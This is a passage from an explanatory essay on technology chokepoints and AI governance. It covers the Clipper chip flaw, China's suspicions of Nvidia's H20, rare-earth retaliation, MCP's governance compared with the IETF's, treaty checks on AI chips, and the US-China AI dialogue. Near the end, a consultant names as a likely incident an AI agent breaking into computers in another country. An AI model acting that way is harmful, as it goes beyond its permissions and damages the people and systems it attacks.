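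Website certificates show what happens when companies cut a country off. In early 2022, sanctions led some Western certificate authorities to stop serving Russian websites, and the Russian government soon set up its own authority. Major Western browsers don't trust its certificates, so some Russians had to switch to a Russian browser to use their bank's website without warnings. The sanctions caused inconvenience, but they also gave Russians a reason to trust a state body that could issue false certificates to spy on them.

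SWIFT remained dominant even after the United States and Europe used it to punish Iran, although Russia and China have both built rival systems. Withholding chips as punishment can also work for years, because nobody can copy an advanced chip factory the way Russia could copy the DNS root zone file. A protocol such as MCP is more like the root zone, because its specification is public. If its maintainers used it to exclude a country, they would soon face a rival version.

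### The Clipper chip and China's suspicions about Nvidia

Foreign buyers may also reject a control before anyone uses it against them. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let the police listen in. It worked like this:

1. Each chip had its own secret key. The government split a copy of the key between two agencies.
2. Every encrypted call began with a data field that identified the chip and contained the key to that call, itself encrypted with the chip's key.
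3. Police with legal authority to tap the call could get both halves of the chip's key, open the field and decrypt the call.

The encryption method was secret, so buyers had to trust the government's claim that it was sound. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw in the design. The receiving chip checked the data field with a code of only 16 bits, so a random fake had one chance in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, of passing. At 38 milliseconds a try, finding a fake that worked took

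65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds

or about 42 minutes. A user could then keep the strong encryption and lock the police out. Few people outside the government bought the chip, since free encryption software was already available and foreign customers had no reason to want a phone that American agencies could tap. The plan was dead by 1996.

China raised a similar fear on 31 July 2025. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. The regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for location tracking in advanced chips. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained any such function.

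Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer published a post arguing against both backdoors and off-switches, citing the Clipper chip as a warning. Nvidia had a commercial interest in saying this, but a secret off-switch would also be a serious risk for the company, because it could lose customers everywhere if even one were discovered.

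Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, particularly for government work. Nvidia's H20 sales fell by almost 99%, from about $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before Washington restricted the chips, to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, after it had allowed sales again. The backdoor scare can't explain the whole fall, because Beijing already wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and the US commerce secretary had reportedly offended Chinese leaders by saying on television that China wasn't getting even America's third-best chips. Beijing later restricted imports of the faster H200 too, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November 2026 of a "paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

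The comparison with Clipper holds for trust, because in both cases a foreign buyer has to believe that one government will use a hidden function only for its stated purpose. Publishing the design would help, but a buyer would still need to check that the chips matched it.

The comparison with Clipper fails in other ways. Clipper gave the police access to what people said, whereas a location check reads none of the data on a chip. An expiring licence doesn't read data either, but it could disable a hospital's or a ministry's computers, which Clipper couldn't do. Buyers also had easy alternatives to Clipper in 1993. A Malaysian data centre operator who dislikes location checks can't download a substitute for an Nvidia chip, so may accept them reluctantly. China is the buyer most able to refuse, because its government can tell companies what to buy and has domestic chipmakers to support.

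### China's answer with minerals

A state that dislikes a control can also retaliate. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals needed for strong magnets, among other things. It has used this position and its supply of other minerals to respond to American trade policy:

| Chinese control | Introduced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on exports to US military users | December 2024 | In force |
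| Ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Export licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths, and for some foreign products made with Chinese ones | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that many people saw China's December 2024 ban as retaliation for tighter American chip controls. The April 2025 licences followed President Trump's tariffs. The October rules imitated American methods. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), the rules were the first Chinese rare-earth controls to cover products made abroad, as US chip controls have long done. They also called for case-by-case review of exports for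 making advanced chips.

This threat seems to have worked. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Beijing announced the wider mineral rules ten days later. After Trump and Xi Jinping met that autumn, each side suspended its new rules for a year. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that China added two months to its own pause on 9 November 2026.

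But China doesn't retaliate against every chip control. The United States restricted remote access to chips on 16 November 2026, and eight days later China still extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban. It may be saving the threat for the trade talks, since the truce between the two countries ends on 10 January.

Smaller countries are more exposed to retaliation. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers ran short of simple chips, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention within two months. The Netherlands also licenses ASML's exports, so a control that depends on Dutch cooperation is vulnerable to the same pressure.

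### National AI programmes

Many governments are trying to depend less on foreign AI. The European Union announced a €20 billion fund in 2025 for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. India rents subsidised computing power to its own developers and funds models in Indian languages. South Korea's government and companies agreed in October 2025 to obtain more than 260,000 Nvidia chips.

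These programmes mainly reduce dependence on foreign hosts and models. An Indian ministry with its own data centre and an open-weight model doesn't have to worry that OpenAI will close its account. It still needs American chips, and large orders like South Korea's increase that dependence. China is the main exception, since it reportedly told state-funded data centres in 2025 to stop using foreign AI chips, even though Chinese factories couldn't make enough good ones. Hosted access will therefore probably weaken as a chokepoint sooner than chips do, at least outside China.

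### Who decides in the IETF and the Agentic AI Foundation

States and users may tolerate a control more easily if they have some say in it. How much say they have differs greatly between internet protocols and agent protocols.

The IETF has no members, and anyone may take part in its working groups. The groups decide by "rough consensus", and participants sometimes hum to show how much support a proposal has. A committee of ten volunteers, drawn at random from people who regularly take part, appoints most of the leaders. No more than two of the ten can have the same employer.

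Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The foundation belongs to the Linux Foundation, an American nonprofit that supports open-source software. Bucknall and colleagues compared its rules with the IETF's:

| | IETF | Agentic AI Foundation and MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Technical contributions | Open to anyone | Open to anyone |
| Choice of leaders | Mostly by the randomly drawn committee | Eight companies appoint one board member each, and lower-paying "gold" members share one more |
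| Terms | Mostly two years | MCP's two lead maintainers serve for life |
| Removal of unpopular leaders | 20 regular participants can start a recall, which needs a three-quarters vote | The community has no way to remove them |

The eight companies are Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The foundation's charter caps this top tier at eight, so a ninth company can't buy equal influence. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter, because they donated the original projects. Only MCP's two lead maintainers can propose changes to how MCP is governed.

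Bucknall and colleagues warn that the maintainers could favour their employers' products or block features that help competitors, though they don't accuse anyone of doing so. The usual reply is that a fast-growing project needs a few people with a coherent plan, and Bucknall and colleagues accept that concentrated power might make security easier to improve. But a small leadership can still be accountable. PyTorch, a widely used AI programming tool that also belongs to the Linux Foundation, lets a large majority of core maintainers remove its leader.

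The IETF has its own critics. Large companies pay employees to work full-time on its standards, although everyone officially takes part as an individual. The most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of the drafts from 2010 to 2019. Some non-profit organisations say its confrontational style keeps them out.

Neither body gives governments a formal role, and a rival state would find the foundation's top tier especially hard to accept because all eight companies in it are American. American law can also reach the projects. In October 2024 the Linux kernel project removed about a dozen Russians from its list of maintainers, citing compliance requirements. Russians could still download the software, but they had lost influence over it. A research academy under the Chinese government is already working on its own standards for agents, so Chinese developers could turn to those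 if they were similarly excluded from MCP.

### Checks that rivals run on each other

No government with a serious AI programme wants a rival to be able to shut that programme down. Some researchers therefore propose a treaty that would let each side check the other's chips but not disable them. If the two sides agreed to limit training, for example, these checks would give each side evidence that the other was complying.

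Such checks would make both sides reveal things they normally hide. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded how ready the necessary tools were in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. A grade of "high" means no technical obstacle remains, "medium" means the tool needs significant work, and "low" means it lacks even a working prototype.

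| Check | What each side would have to reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking shipments of chips | Sales and delivery records | High |
| Regular inspections of data centres | Where its chips are and how many it has | High |
| Inspections of chip factories | Production volumes and perhaps trade secrets | Medium |
| Auditors inside AI companies | Research plans and results | Medium |
| Location reports from the chips | Where every chip is at any time | Low |
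| Limits or monitors built into the chips | Chip designs, and samples to take apart | Low |

Location reports get a low grade despite the successful tests on H100s because those tests relied on keys that Nvidia had put in the chips. China would have to trust an American company's keys, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. A treaty would need hardware that both sides could inspect, or devices that they built together.

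Counting chips is the most mature option, but even a small error leaves room for cheating. If a country declares a million H100s and inspectors can count them to within 2%, it could hide 20,000. Running at 40% of full speed, those chips would pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks. Inspectors would also need other evidence, such as records from chip factories or the power use of suspicious buildings.

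Nuclear arms control offers a partial precedent. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Missiles are easier to check than data centres, because a missile in a silo has one obvious use, while a data centre can switch from weather forecasts to AI training overnight.

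The United States and China would also have different things to lose. Chinese companies own only a small share of the world's AI chips, so a limit on new chips could lock in the American lead. In return, China might demand better access to chips, which US export controls deny it. The United States would have to open far more data centres to inspectors than China would, and most of those centres are privately owned.

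Barnett and colleagues describe a blunter treaty that would stop all production of new AI chips. Rivals could check this fairly easily, because advanced chip factories are large, rare and hard to hide. Neither side would have to show what its existing chips were doing. But the ban would also stop production of AI chips for medicine and science, and existing chips would stay in use. Barnett and colleagues also describe a strategy that doesn't need a treaty, in which states threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. Each side would still have to find out about those projects, presumably through espionage.

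### What the US-China dialogue has produced

TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI. At their Washington summit in September, they added a channel for reporting AI incidents and planned another round of talks for November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Before travelling to Shenzhen that month, Bessent said the dialogue would also let the two countries share good practices for testing advanced models (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

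Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This goes further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports a vaguer account from China's state news agency, which said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions a way to check the promise. Checking it would be hard, because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply pressed a button.

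The incident channel needs less trust, because a government would reveal a problem only after it had happened. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each country would still have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents first, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He suggests that a likely trigger for a report would be an agent breaking into computers in the other country. Governments might hesitate to report such a case, since it would show a rival what their companies' systems can do.

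Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Bessent's and Xi's reported remarks in November do not mention inspections, chip counts or limits on training. Bessent said the military pledge had nothing to do with competition, and promised tighter chip restrictions in the same interview. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had suggested in May that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. Separate meetings may help the talks begin, but any treaty that relied on counting chips would have to address both subjects together.
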